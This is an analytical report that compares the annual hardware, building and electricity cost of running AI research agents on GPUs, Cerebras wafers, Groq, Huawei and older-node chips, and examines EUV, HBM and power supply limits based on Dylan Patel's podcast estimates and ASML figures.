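Thirty Cerebras wafers serve 117 sessions at the speed OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reference model might be slower, especially with all 117 running at once.

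The DF1000 figures are for a 64-chip system with the same bandwidth efficiency and fixed delay as the Nvidia rack. Each chip would need about 45 gigabytes of memory, not much more than the 38 that the company's marketing suggests. Memory capacity may therefore be a smaller problem than it first appears, provided the network between the chips is good enough.

### Annual cost of the middle budget

The next table scales each option to one researcher-equivalent. Cerebras now uses GPUs for prefill in its own cloud, so its row does too.

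| Option | Power (kW) | Hardware capital | Building capital | Prefill, annual cost | Decode, annual cost | Total annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 0.36 | $11,300 | $4,300 | $1,300 | $3,100 | $4,400 |
| 7 nm chip with the same memory | 0.45 | $14,000 | $5,400 | $2,400 | $3,100 | $5,500 |
| First Groq chip | 1.15 | $11,500 | $13,800 | $800 | $5,600 | $6,400 |
| Groq 3 with GB300s | 0.35 | $11,100 | $4,300 | $1,300 | $3,000 | $4,400 |
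| Cerebras, with GB300s for prefill | 0.38 | $14,200 | $4,500 | $1,300 | $4,100 | $5,400 |
| DF1000 | 0.66 | Unknown | $7,900 | – | – | $1,600 plus hardware |

One GB300 can supply five to six researcher-equivalents. It uses 0.4 joules per new input token and 8 per output token, so a researcher-day takes 6.3 kilowatt-hours, or 7.6 with overhead. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, that costs 61 cents. The annual total includes twice this electricity cost because it counts full power even when the hardware is idle.

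At 35 tokens per second, finishing the day's output in eight hours takes two agents working side by side.

The 7 nm chip costs 24% more, entirely because of prefill. Operators can reduce this gap with chunked prefill, which Epoch AI includes in its model. A GPU running decode has idle arithmetic units, and chunked prefill uses them to process input for other requests. In the best case, a step takes only as long as the slower of prefill and decode. The annual cost falls to about $3,100 for the GB300 and $3,400 for the 7 nm chip, a difference of 8%. But speculative decoding needs the same idle units, and the older chip has fewer of them.

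The Horinger data centre, which uses real Huawei chips, needs $79,000 of capital and 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of 8-bit arithmetic. A GB300 has the 8-bit speed of about 2.5 H100s, so the same arithmetic costs about $34,000 including the building and needs 0.8 kilowatts. If the rest of the system scales in the same way, a researcher-equivalent at Horinger would cost about $10,000 a year. That is nearly twice as much as one running on the hypothetical 7 nm chip, probably because of differences in design and memory.

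The first Groq chip uses the most energy per output token, about 32 joules. Buildings and electricity make up more than 40% of its annual cost, compared with about 20% for the GB300.

If wafers also handled prefill, the Cerebras total would rise to about $7,400, because a wafer costs 16 times as much as a GPU but is only about six times faster at prefill. Prefill hardly uses the wafer's very high memory bandwidth.

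The DF1000 has no public price. To match the GB300's annual cost, it would have to sell for about $20,000, including its share of the server. If it used 0.6 kilowatts instead of 1.5, that price would rise to about $27,000.

Taalas's HC1 can't run the reference model. It could produce the day's 2 million output tokens with Llama 3.1 8B for 1.5 cents, based on company cost figures reported by TrendForce, but a model that small couldn't do the research itself.

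### Which assumptions change the order

| Total annual cost | GB300 | 7 nm chip | First Groq chip | Groq 3 with GB300s | Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $4,400 | $5,500 | $6,400 | $4,400 | $5,400 |
| Electricity at $0.16 per kWh | $4,700 | $5,900 | $7,400 | $4,700 | $5,700 |
| Building at $20,000 per kW | $4,800 | $6,000 | $7,600 | $4,700 | $5,800 |
| Hardware lasts two years | $7,400 | $9,100 | $9,400 | $7,300 | $9,100 |
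| Hardware lasts six years | $3,500 | $4,300 | $5,400 | $3,400 | $4,200 |
| Hardware busy 25% of the time | $8,900 | $11,000 | $12,800 | $8,700 | $10,800 |
| At least 100 tokens per second per user | $9,500 | $10,600 | $6,400 | $6,400 | $5,400 |

Doubling the electricity price adds 7% to the cost of the GB300 and 15% to that of the first Groq chip, but doesn't change how the options rank on cost. Chip life and utilisation matter much more, but they affect all the options similarly.

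Higher speeds do reverse the ranking, and Cerebras becomes cheaper than the GB300 at about 55 tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second, a GB300 rack must finish each step in 10 milliseconds, and the fixed delay takes up half of that. The remaining time is enough to read the caches of only about 69 sessions, so the rack's total output falls by more than 60%. With Groq 3 chips added, the GPUs no longer have to handle the weights and can serve about 123 sessions. Cerebras already runs much faster than 100 tokens per second, so its cost stays the same.

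That crossing point is probably too favourable to Cerebras. Cerebras's advertised speed of 750 tokens per second may already include speculative decoding, which the GB300 estimate leaves out. Epoch AI thinks most large providers use it, and finds that it can triple decode throughput at the same batch size. If speculative decoding doubled both the speed and the output of each GPU step, the GB300's cost at 35 tokens per second would fall to about $2,600, and Cerebras would become cheaper only above about 200 tokens per second.

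GPUs can run even faster with special software, though at a high price. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, which compiles the whole decode phase into one continuously running program, much as Groq's compiler schedules a model in advance. Running GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights, eight B200s reached 340 tokens per second for a single user, but they can't serve anyone else while doing so. At SemiAnalysis's ownership cost of $1.95 an hour for each B200, decode alone would cost nearly $13,000 a year for the middle budget, three times as much as on Cerebras, even with the short contexts used in the test.

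GPUs are more flexible because an operator can move them between fast and slow service with a software change, whereas the share of specialised chips is fixed when the operator orders them. SemiAnalysis argues that a wrong guess about demand leaves expensive fast machines idle. If Cerebras wafers were busy only a quarter of the time while GPUs stayed busy half the time, the Cerebras total would be about $9,500, which would cancel out its advantage even at 100 tokens per second.

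Customers seem willing to pay for speed. According to Xie and colleagues, Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times as much as the standard service for 2.5 times the speed. They spent most of their AI budget on it in April. In the table, going from 35 to 100 tokens per second only doubles the cost on GB300s, so a provider could make a good profit on fast service even with GPUs.

### Waiting agents and lost caches

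Caches also take up memory while agents wait for programs or experiments. Suppose each of the day's 2,000 requests produces 1,000 tokens and is followed by a 10-second wait. On the first Groq chip, an agent would write for 3 seconds and then wait for 10, so its cache would be idle about three quarters of the time. The chip has no cheaper memory to move the cache to, so an operator would need about four times as many chips for caches, and the annual cost would rise from $6,400 to about $17,000.

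The other systems handle waiting better. A GB300 rack has 20,000 gigabytes of memory, and the caches for 510 sessions take up only about 3,600 of that. Cerebras can move caches to its DDR5 servers. A DF1000 with 45 gigabytes would have no room to spare and would also need a second layer of memory.

Losing the caches altogether would cost even more, because all 200 million cached tokens would have to go through prefill again each day. That would raise the GB300's annual cost from $4,400 to about $20,000. SemiAnalysis saw this problem when replaying recorded coding-agent sessions on Kimi K3. After loading the model, eight B300s had room to cache only 3.25 million tokens. With more than eight requests at once, less than 10% of the input was in the cache, compared with 95% in theory. A cheap chip with too little memory could therefore cost several times as much as its token rate suggests.

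More compact caches would increase the 7 nm chip's cost disadvantage. DeepSeek V4's form of attention shrinks the cache about 50-fold for a context of a million tokens. If the reference model's caches were a tenth of their size, a GB300 could serve ten times as many sessions in decode, and its annual cost would fall to about $1,600, compared with about $2,700 for the 7 nm chip. The 7 nm chip's disadvantage would grow from 24% to about 65% because prefill, where arithmetic speed matters most, would make up most of the cost.

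### When a free old chip costs too much to run

An operator may already own older chips or be able to get them for almost nothing. The old chip then has no hardware cost but still needs a building and electricity. Let x be its energy penalty, the energy it uses for a given amount of work relative to a new chip. The two cost the same when

x = 1 + annual hardware cost of the new chip / annual building and electricity cost of the new chip

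For the GB300, this is 1 + $19,700 / $4,800, or about 5. A free chip that uses more than about five times as much energy per token therefore costs more to run than a new GB300 costs to buy and run.

| Change in assumptions | Break-even energy penalty |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 5.1 |
| Electricity at $0.16 per kWh | 4.0 |
| New hardware lasts six years | 4.0 |
| New hardware lasts two years | 8.4 |
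| Space in an existing building, with no other use | 13 |

For the same computation, a 7 nm chip uses an estimated 1.4 times as much energy as a 5 nm chip, and a 16 nm chip uses an estimated 3 times as much. A free chip from either older node would therefore be worth running if its design and memory were as good as the new chip's.

Most old chips also have older designs. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that the GB300 delivers up to 25 times the performance per watt of Hopper chips on DeepSeek V4 Pro. This gap again comes from the design, not the node. If a Hopper chip used 25 times as much energy for the same work, it would be too expensive to run even if the chip were free.

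The gap is smaller in a test of GLM-5 at 80 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis found that a million tokens cost $1.06 on an H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, and $0.29 on a B200. It estimates that the chips cost $1.41 and $1.95 per hour respectively, which implies that the B200 produces about five times as many tokens per hour. If an H200 draws 1.5 kilowatts with overhead, the same as the chips at xAI's Colossus, its energy penalty is about 3.5. The break-even penalty against a B200 is about 3.9, so an operator who already owned H200s would do slightly better to keep them.

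Most of the B200's advantage in that test came from 4-bit arithmetic, which cut its cost per token to about a third. The other hardware and software changes contributed only a factor of 1.2. A designer could build 4-bit circuits on an older node too, so a new 7 nm chip could be more efficient than an old one.

The break-even penalty applies only if the operator can get more power. At a site whose grid connection is already full, replacing a free old chip can pay off even when its penalty is well below break-even, because a new chip would produce more with the same power.

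### Salaries, token prices and sold-out chips

At Anthropic's figure of $150 an hour for human researchers, a 2,000-hour year costs $300,000. For every option in the original comparison with a known or assumed price, the middle budget costs 1.5% to 2.1% of that. The high budget uses four times as many tokens and would cost $18,000 to $26,000, less than a tenth of the researcher's pay.

Checking the work costs much more than producing it. Two hours of human review for each researcher-day would cost $75,000 a year, 17 times as much as the GB300 hardware and power. A model that needed a tenth less review would save the operator $7,500 a year, more than free inference would.

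Customer prices are much higher than these hardware costs. SemiAnalysis found that the cheapest providers of Kimi K3 charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at the end of July. At those prices, the middle budget would cost $81 a day, or about $20,000 a year, before any charge for cached input. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, it would cost $470 a day, or nearly $118,000 a year. Both models may be more expensive to run than the reference model, and the prices also have to cover development, staff and profit.

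If GB300s are available at their normal price, an operator who only needs 35 tokens per second has little reason to choose the 7 nm chip. But GPU rental prices rise when supply is short. At about $3.50 an hour for a GB300, renting GPUs would cost as much as owning the 7 nm chips. At $4 an hour, renting would cost $6,300 a year per researcher-equivalent, about the same as the first Groq chip would cost if its agents never had to wait.

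If no GPUs are available at any price, the operator has to compare the cost of the alternative chip with the value of the work. Huawei's hardware, at about $10,000 a year, would cost half as much as buying tokens at Kimi K3's prices and about 3% of a researcher's pay. DeepSeek has run part of its official V4 service on Huawei chips since the model's release, according to SemiAnalysis. The first Groq chip with waiting agents, at about $17,000, would leave little profit at Kimi K3's prices but still be far cheaper than hiring a person.

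Electricity supply may then become the tighter limit. A site with 100 megawatts for computing equipment could support about 277,000 researcher-equivalents on GB300s, but only about 87,000 on first-generation Groq chips, even if the agents running on the Groq chips never had to wait.

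## How much leading-edge supply the alternatives save

On the middle token budget, one researcher-equivalent needs about 0.36 kilowatts of GB300s, so a gigawatt of these chips could supply about 2.8 million researcher-equivalents. How many gigawatts chipmakers can add each year depends on their factories and, in the long run, on how many EUV machines ASML builds. An alternative design adds to the total only if it avoids whichever input is scarce at the time.

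### Patel's EUV ceiling

Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimated how much AI hardware the world's EUV machines could support. Patel runs SemiAnalysis. His calculation starts with one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips:

1. A gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM.
2. Each 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them with EUV. The 3 nm wafers therefore need 1.1 million EUV passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
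3. An EUV machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year. Each gigawatt a year therefore occupies about 3.5 machines.
4. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. Patel expects ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700.
5. If all 700 worked only on AI chips, they could support about 200 gigawatts of new chips a year.

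This is a high ceiling. Patel puts the data centre capacity added in the United States in 2026 at about 20 gigawatts. At his rate of machines per gigawatt, this capacity would occupy 70 machines, about a quarter of those already installed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take up about a quarter of the ceiling.

The 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion and support a data centre worth about $50 billion, so chipmakers could afford to pay much more for them. Higher prices wouldn't quickly produce more machines, though. Each one needs a light source, two very precise moving stages and about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, and Patel thinks few people have the skills to make these parts. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report*, and many of them would have to expand too.

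### ASML's own figures

ASML (2026) said in July that it could build about 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 shipped in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). Patel's forecast was therefore slightly too high for 2026 and too low for the following years. If production stayed at 110 a year after 2028, chipmakers would have about 755 machines by the end of 2030.

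Machines shipped in 2030 would add little to that year's output, because ASML has to take each one apart for transport, then spend several months rebuilding and testing it. Excluding them, the total is about 645 machines.

The speed of the machines is much less certain. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. The rating is for a fixed dose of light, and layers that need more light take longer. Machines in a factory also lose time between jobs. The website Live in the Future assumes an average of 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, or 1.4 million passes, which is 2.4 times Patel's estimate. The website isn't a strong source, but Patel doesn't explain his much lower figure.

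Patel also ignores future gains in speed to keep the calculation simple. ASML plans to introduce a machine in early 2027 that is rated at 260 wafers an hour. TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output* (2026) reports that a stronger light source could raise the rate to 330 by the end of the decade. Chipmakers can also upgrade the machines they have, and ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) links growth in its service revenue partly to such upgrades.

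The table shows how the ceiling changes with each assumption. Every row uses Patel's 2 million passes per gigawatt.

| Assumption | EUV machines | Passes per machine per year (millions) | New AI chips per year (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 0.59 | 205 |
| Patel's estimate, with half the machines making other chips | 350 | 0.59 | 105 |
| ASML's planned production | 755 | 0.59 | 225 |
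| ASML's planned production, without machines shipped in 2030 | 645 | 0.59 | 190 |
| ASML's planned production, with all machines 50% faster | 755 | 0.89 | 335 |
| ASML's planned production, at Live in the Future's speed | 755 | 1.4 | 530 |

Changing the assumed speed could more than double the result, but ASML's production plans barely affect it. The number of EUV passes needed per gigawatt will also change. Newer nodes use more EUV layers, but 3D DRAM, which Patel expects around the end of the decade, would store many more bits per pass.

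Patel expects EUV to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, and thinks the main shortage until then is of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chipmakers install their machines. But EUV may start to limit production sooner. In October, ASML's chief executive said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand (RTTNews, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026). Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen estimates that TSMC could get 38 EUV machines in 2027 but would want about 45 (LaPedus, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, 2026).

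### Which products avoid the scarce inputs

| Product | Node | EUV for the processor | HBM | Advanced packaging | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 4 nm class | Needed | Needed | Needed | In volume production |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 5 nm | Needed | Avoided | CoWoS avoided | In commercial service |
| Groq 3 | 4 nm | Needed | Avoided, but the GPUs beside it need it | Avoided, but the GPUs beside it need it | In volume production |
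| Taalas HC1 | 6 nm | Needed for a few layers | Avoided | Avoided | Public demonstration |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7 nm class | Avoided | Needed | Needed | In commercial service |
| Dongfang Suanxin DF1000 | 14 nm | Avoided | Avoided | Needed, for bonding | No confirmed delivery |
| First Groq chip | 14 nm | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Replaced by Groq 3 |

Outside China, the best-selling alternatives, Cerebras's wafer and Groq 3, avoid HBM but use trailing EUV nodes. Live in the Future puts Samsung's 4 nm process at about 15 EUV layers, so the 10,000 wafers Samsung makes each month for Groq 3 need 1.8 million EUV passes a year. At Patel's speed, those passes occupy three EUV machines.

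Huawei's Ascend is the only EUV-free processor in the table with large current sales, and it needs HBM.

A chip that needs less of one input may need more of another, so avoiding an input isn't always a net saving. The next table uses the previous section's estimates for the middle token budget, with about 1,600 square millimetres of processor silicon and 288 gigabytes of HBM for each GB300.

| Needed for one researcher-equivalent | EUV-made processor silicon at 35 tokens/s per user (mm²) | HBM at 35 tokens/s per user (GB) | EUV-made processor silicon at 100 tokens/s per user (mm²) | HBM at 100 tokens/s per user (GB) |
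|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 290 | 52 | 620 | 111 |
| GB300 with Groq 3 | 300 | 48 | 430 | 69 |
| Cerebras, with GB300s for prefill | 590 | 16 | 590 | 16 |
| 7 nm chip with the same memory | 0 | 64 | 0 | 123 |
| First Groq chip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 35 tokens per second, Cerebras saves 70% of the HBM but uses twice as much EUV-made processor silicon. Adding Groq 3 chips to GPUs saves almost nothing at that speed. At 100 tokens per second, adding them saves about 30% of the silicon and nearly 40% of the HBM, because the GPUs would otherwise spend much of their time reading weights for few users.

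The 7 nm chip's processor, by contrast, needs no EUV, but its slower prefill means that an operator has to buy about a quarter more chips, each with its own HBM. If the prefill chips used GDDR, HBM use would fall to about 37 gigabytes at 35 tokens per second, though an operator of newer chips could make the same change.

The 7 nm chip also requires some EUV capacity, because its DRAM is made with EUV. In Patel's calculation, 3 nm wafers account for 1.1 million of the 2 million EUV passes. If the 5 nm wafers need about 15 passes each, that leaves 0.8 million for DRAM. A gigawatt of 7 nm chips with the same memory would therefore still need about 40% as much EUV capacity.

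### "Can't we just use TSMC's older fabs?"

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether chipmakers could get around an EUV shortage by going back to 7 nm. He pointed out that Nvidia's newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, only about three times the 312 trillion of the 7 nm A100, and that part of the gain comes from better design. He guessed that 7 nm capacity might be 150,000 wafers a month, about the same as at 3 nm. Even if each wafer provided half as much computing power, he thought this could add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

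Dylan Patel replied that this might happen if computing power became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity, but was unlikely on a large scale. There is already some evidence that buyers will pay for older hardware. He knew of AI companies renting H100s for two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour, when the full cost of providing one is about $1.40 an hour.

His first objection was that 16-bit speed is the wrong comparison. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit arithmetic, but Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit. This is a good argument against making more A100s, but a new 7 nm chip could have 4-bit circuits too.

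Patel then argued that comparing arithmetic speed misses most of the difference between older and newer nodes, because large models run on many chips. DeepSeek used 160 GPUs to serve one of its models. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes per second, between chips in a rack at about one terabyte per second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. A newer node fits more arithmetic capacity on each chip, so less data has to cross the slower connections.

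This matters less for a 7 nm chip with the GB300's memory and network, because it needs extra chips only for prefill. Network delays matter less during prefill, since the chips process many tokens at once.

As evidence, Patel said that Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as Hopper on DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens per second. But both generations use 4 nm-class processes, as he acknowledged, so a 7 nm design could copy some of the improvements behind this gap. Patel said that other improvements would be impossible at 7 nm, but he didn't say which. If these include the fastest links between chips, a 7 nm system would fall behind when users want high speeds.

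Patel said that putting several older dies in one package works and that Huawei had done it with two, but that a 3 nm chip can use the same packaging. That makes 3 nm the better choice when both are available. If 3 nm production is sold out, a 7 nm chip can still be worth using because the alternative is no chip.

Memory supply is a more serious problem than any of these. A 7 nm processor with HBM competes with newer processors for the same memory and packaging. It adds to the total supply only when processors are scarcer than HBM, and Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. While the shortage lasts, using HBM in a 7 nm processor probably leaves less for better processors.

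### From wafers to researcher-equivalents

The host's 150,000 wafers a month was only a guess, so the table starts with 10,000. It assumes that each wafer holds 60 dies of nearly the maximum size, or 70 of Groq's slightly smaller ones, and that 70% of them are usable. It also assumes that a DF1000 contains three large dies, since its advertised speed is hard to explain with one.

| One year's output from 10,000 wafers a month | 7 nm chip with HBM | DF1000, 14 nm | First Groq chip, 14 nm |
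|---|---|---|---|
| Usable dies (millions) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Dies per chip | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Chips (millions) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| Equipment power (GW) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Researcher-equivalents (millions) | 11 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| HBM (millions of GB) | 730 | 0 | 0 |

A year's production of even the first Groq chip could supply a million researcher-equivalents, about 100 times the number of people who worked at leading AI companies when Epoch AI made its estimate. Factories with older nodes could therefore supply a lot of research, if the model can do the work. The total would be smaller if agents often had to wait for tools.

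The 7 nm result may be too high. It implies 24,000 processor wafers per gigawatt, while Patel's figure for Rubin is 55,000. His figure probably includes the other 3 nm chips in each rack, and he may assume that fewer dies work. If the 7 nm chip also needed 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, it would supply about 5 million researcher-equivalents instead of 11 million.

At the host's 150,000 wafers a month, the first estimate gives about 75 gigawatts a year and Patel's ratio gives about 33. The host's 50 to 100 gigawatts was therefore a fair guess considering those wafers alone. But at Patel's 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, producing 33 to 75 gigawatts a year would also take between 470,000 and 1.1 million DRAM wafers a month.

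Factories running the older 28 nm and 16 nm processes also already make chips for cars, network equipment and household electronics. A wafer has room for about 1,300 chips of 50 square millimetres, so diverting 10,000 wafers a month to AI could displace 13 million chips of that size each month. Carmakers can't finish a car without some of these chips, even though they cost very little.

Chipmakers are repurposing at least some older factories. Sankar reports that TSMC is converting some 28 nm capacity in Taiwan to 3 nm. Patel says that Micron has bought a factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips to expand memory production. While clean rooms are scarce, an older factory's building may be worth more than the process it runs now.

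However, Patel says a company can't quickly turn a logic factory into a DRAM factory, because the two need different sets of machines. Even moving between generations of DRAM takes a lot of new equipment.

### The next shortages

Most chips that avoid HBM still use another kind of DRAM, which is also scarce. Patel expects the memory shortage to continue because manufacturers built hardly any new factories when prices were low. New factories take about two years to build, so he expects little relief before late 2027 or 2028.

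Until then, much of the extra memory has to come from other products. A wafer of HBM stores a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte of HBM displaces three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The 52 gigabytes for one researcher-equivalent on GB300s therefore displace as much DRAM as there is in 13 to 17 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each. Patel thinks smartphone sales could fall from 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027, mostly because cheaper phones will become too expensive to make.

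The host suggested using ordinary DRAM for agents that can work slowly, which would avoid that loss of bits. Patel answered that bandwidth per wafer matters more than bits per wafer. By his figures, HBM4 delivers 20 to 40 times as much data per second as DDR5 through the same length of the processor's edge, so with DDR5 the arithmetic units would be idle most of the time.

He also doubts that customers want slow agents. He estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of Claude Opus 4.6 to a quarter or a fifth by running it at half the speed, yet Anthropic doesn't offer this option. At half speed, a job that takes hours would take most of a day. But this price cut would come from larger batches on HBM, so the lack of such an offer is weak evidence about demand for much slower and cheaper services. An operator with no access to HBM might accept lower speeds anyway.

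Bonding DRAM to the processor removes the edge limit but requires bonding machines. Each processor wafer needs at least one successful bond to a DRAM wafer, and more if each processor carries several layers of memory. A manufacturer would have to install enough of these machines before it could turn 14 nm wafers into large numbers of DF1000s.

New factories for older nodes would also depend on ASML for immersion machines. ASML expected to be able to build about 130 in 2026, with the same planned increases as for EUV, and Tom's Hardware reports that these won't fully meet demand either. The number needed for AI chips might still be manageable. If we assume that a 7 nm wafer needs 40 immersion passes and that a machine completes 150 passes an hour for 90% of the year, 10,000 wafers a month would occupy about four machines.

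Adding design staff and software takes longer than getting wafers from an existing factory. A new chip typically takes about 18 months, so a 7 nm chip begun in late 2026 would arrive in mid-2028, when Patel expects EUV to be replacing clean rooms as the main limit. That could be good timing, but the chip would also need software that runs current models well. A design with many weak processors also needs more network equipment, as Huawei's systems do.

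### How a chip shortage becomes a power shortage

An AI company that wanted a gigawatt of GB300s but couldn't get them would need 1.25 gigawatts of 7 nm chips, 1.8 gigawatts of DF1000s or 3.2 gigawatts of first-generation Groq chips to do the same research. Each substitute reduces the need for scarce chips but uses more electricity.

The exchange makes sense when power would otherwise go unused. If a one-gigawatt site can get only 600 megawatts of GB300s, they would support about 1.7 million researcher-equivalents. Filling the remaining 400 megawatts with 7 nm chips would add 0.9 million, and filling it with Groq's first chip instead would add 0.35 million. But if enough GB300s were available to fill the site, any power given to Groq's chips would support less than a third as many researcher-equivalents as the same power given to GB300s.

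On a larger scale, the host's proposal could quickly use up the available power. Producing 33 to 75 gigawatts of 7 nm chips a year would require 1.7 to 4 times as much new data centre capacity as Patel estimates the United States will add in 2026.

Patel doesn't expect power to be the main limit for long. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years, and companies that can't get a grid connection can install gas turbines. But ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says in the company's Strategic report that electricity supply won't grow fast enough if the energy demand of leading AI models follows its current trend. ASML benefits from this argument because it sells the machines for making more efficient chips, but Cerebras has also blamed power shortages for late deliveries.

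China probably has the strongest case for using older chips that need more electricity. Patel says its power supply has grown much faster than that of the United States, and export controls prevent its chipmakers from buying EUV machines. Making a 7 nm processor in China therefore doesn't displace production of a 3 nm one, as it might at TSMC. But Huawei is also short of HBM, so a design such as the DF1000 would be more useful there than another processor that needs HBM.

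China's older nodes still depend on foreign equipment. According to Patel, all of its 7 nm and 14 nm capacity uses ASML's deep ultraviolet machines. Export rules already block sales of the most advanced of these to China, though Tom's Hardware reports that the country will still provide about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026. Patel expects China to make its own deep ultraviolet machines by 2030, perhaps about 100 a year, but says that number is little more than a guess. He also expects it to have working EUV machines by then, but not to produce them in large numbers.
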